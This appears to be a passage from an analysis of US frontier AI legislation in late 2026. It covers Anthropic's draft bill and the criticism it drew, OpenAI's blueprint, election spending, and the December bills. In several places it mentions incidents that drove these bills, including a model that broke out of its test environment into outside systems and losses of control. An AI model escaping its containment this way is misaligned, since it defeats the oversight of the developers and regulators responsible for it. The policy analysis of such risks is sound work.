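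Bullock suggested a defence of the weak shutdown power, which is that a president who disliked a company could easily abuse a stronger power. Anthropic had good reason to worry about this, since the Pentagon had banned it in February and the government had made it suspend its models in June. This risk helps explain the requirement for a judge's order, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would have stopped state courts from suspending a model, since the president does not control those courts.

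Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied within days in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced. He wrote that congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the company had not worked out how to put its newest ideas into legal language. He confirmed that the threshold came from California law and said it was probably time to reconsider it. He also said Anthropic would rewrite the clause on state laws to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He defended the need for a meaningful legal test for stopping a model, but agreed that the test must not be so strict that nobody could ever use the power.

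Cimino cited two of the draft's provisions as examples of how Anthropic had responded to the summer's incidents. One would let a court halt a model that a company used only internally, and the other would require developers to report a model that broke out of its test environment and got into outside systems. Mowshowitz welcomed the power over internal use as a big improvement, though FRONTIER had already given the Secretary of Commerce that power in July. FRONTIER also required developers to report a loss of control. Hashim gives the draft more credit for its rules on companies' security and on the risks of AI that does AI research.

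On November 30 Amodei published an outline that went well beyond the draft. He proposed mandatory risk assessments before training, independent evaluators with "employee-like access", government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* notes that he still rejected a pause. Amodei may always have wanted more than the draft contained, as Cimino's statement implies, but he may also have been responding to the election and the great deal of criticism that came in the six weeks between the two texts.

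### OpenAI's positions and the case against letting developers draft

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a check on new models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, with private assessors doing some of the work. The critique points out that the check is only as strong as CAISI's staff. It suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, faster and more independently.

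In the blueprint, OpenAI also accepted liability for severe harms, without blanket protection from lawsuits. In April it had supported the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers who published safety reports. The change would matter more if OpenAI had proposed a legal standard rather than stating liability only as a principle. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for standards to keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence.

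The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, is among those who fear that leading developers want regulation as a barrier to entry. The federal texts only partly support this fear. A newcomer would have to spend $1 billion on AI before FRONTIER required it to write a safety framework, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's draft would have let companies choose among lightly regulated evaluators, and this would not have cost a small competitor much either. Anthropic seems to have worried more about the government than about new rivals. Requiring official approval for every advanced model would create a more serious barrier, especially if approvals were slow.

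Defenders of developers' involvement can point to the companies' knowledge. Few outsiders have seen how evaluators work inside an AI company, and Cimino promised proposals based on Anthropic's experience with them. He also argued that some members of Congress will not vote for any safety law unless it limits regulation elsewhere, so somebody has to write a compromise they can accept. If the companies that favour regulation stay away, legislators will still hear from those that oppose it.

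Mowshowitz mainly objects that a company's draft becomes the standard against which other proposals are judged. Everyone knows that companies ask for less regulation than they could accept. But when the developer with the strongest reputation for caution proposes a weak bill, legislators who want more regulation start to look extreme. Hashim feared that passing such a bill would also use up Congress's willingness to act and prevent a stronger law later.

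The anchoring argument is strongest when a draft circulates privately, because the legislators who receive it may not hear from anyone who has found its flaws. After Anthropic's draft leaked, outside lawyers examined it over a weekend, and Anthropic promised almost immediately to change it. Anthropic could have gotten this scrutiny earlier by publishing the draft, as Obernolte and Trahan had done with theirs.

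### Election money

Technology companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the rules. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, much of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman. Its organisers want one national framework instead of separate state laws. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

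Brockman was paying for a campaign against state regulation while his company published proposals for federal regulation. The two are compatible if he sincerely wants a single national law, although together they resemble hedging.

Meta put $65 million into politics and took $25 million back in October, according to a post by the reporter Teddy Schleifer that Mowshowitz quotes. The withdrawal cut Meta's planned spending by about 40%, which Schleifer called unusual. Some AI safety campaigners took it as a sign that their opponents were weaker than Washington had believed. Meta may also have decided that the spending was doing the company more harm than good, or that it was less necessary after Meta signed the accord.

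Democrats won both chambers in November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills, so the poll doesn't show that most voters wanted the FRONTIER Act. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the election result is weak evidence of whether either side's spending worked.

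In Utah, Fiefia ran for the state Senate after the White House helped stop his AI bill. He beat a sitting Republican senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The bill did not keep Republican voters from choosing him, though they may have done so for other reasons.

### The December proposals

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

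| | Revised FRONTIER | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Requirements | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Federal safety standards, for internal use as well as release |
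| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI progress. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's bill would largely write into law what the Trump administration was already doing. If they are right, developers already faced something close to a licensing system, but without published rules or a clear way to appeal.

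None of the three proposals appears to have taken up the distinctive parts of Anthropic's draft. Their sponsors want the government itself to be able to block a model, and rejected the override of stronger state laws. Trahan's revision adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build new ones, which Anthropic's draft also covered, but the incidents had made that subject hard to ignore, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The SAFE AI Act includes something similar to Amodei's idea of evaluators inside companies, but Bullock had already said in October that bills with embedded auditors were coming.

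### What lobbying, incidents and voters each changed

Developers that wanted Congress to override state laws had the largest setbacks between June and December. The proposed override was first narrowed from a three-year freeze to three areas of regulation, which took seven weeks. The FRONTIER text is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach is unlikely to explain the change. Lobbying by state lawmakers and campaign groups, not developers, probably explains it.

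Trahan narrowed preemption further on November 19, when she published a plan to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Several more incidents had become public by then, but the senators' draft in September and Anthropic's in October still overrode state laws, which suggests that the incidents alone had not made preemption unacceptable. In June, a Democrat who wanted a safety law had to accept preemption to get Republican votes. After the election, which came 16 days before her announcement, Trahan could expect a Democratic House in January, and she was ready to go on without Obernolte, who has not joined the new version.

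The incidents had more effect on what the bills cover. Before the summer, most proposals dealt with what happens when a company releases a model. The new ones deal much more with tests, internal use and AI systems that build other AI systems, where the incidents had started. The breach at Hugging Face probably had little to do with the power to stop a model, since the FRONTIER text sets out that power in a long and detailed section and is dated only a day after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Trahan had been thinking about dangerous capabilities since Anthropic announced Mythos, so Anthropic's disclosure of what its model could do probably did more for federal regulation than the bill the company later drafted.

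The effect of developers' own lobbying is harder to determine. Congress passed no law imposing federal duties on them, which suited the companies that wanted none. CNA's report mentions heavy lobbying by large technology companies, but also a divided Congress. The president preferred voluntary pledges and would have been an obstacle to legislation even without lobbying. The companies' clearest success was the accord, which contains promises instead of the penalties a statute would have included, but they negotiated it with an administration that already wanted the industry to police itself.

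Companies that resist federal duties still have the easier task, because Democrats will lack the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities in both chambers needed to override a veto. But companies that want to get rid of state laws are in a worse position than in June, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Those states can pass their own frontier AI laws while Congress argues.
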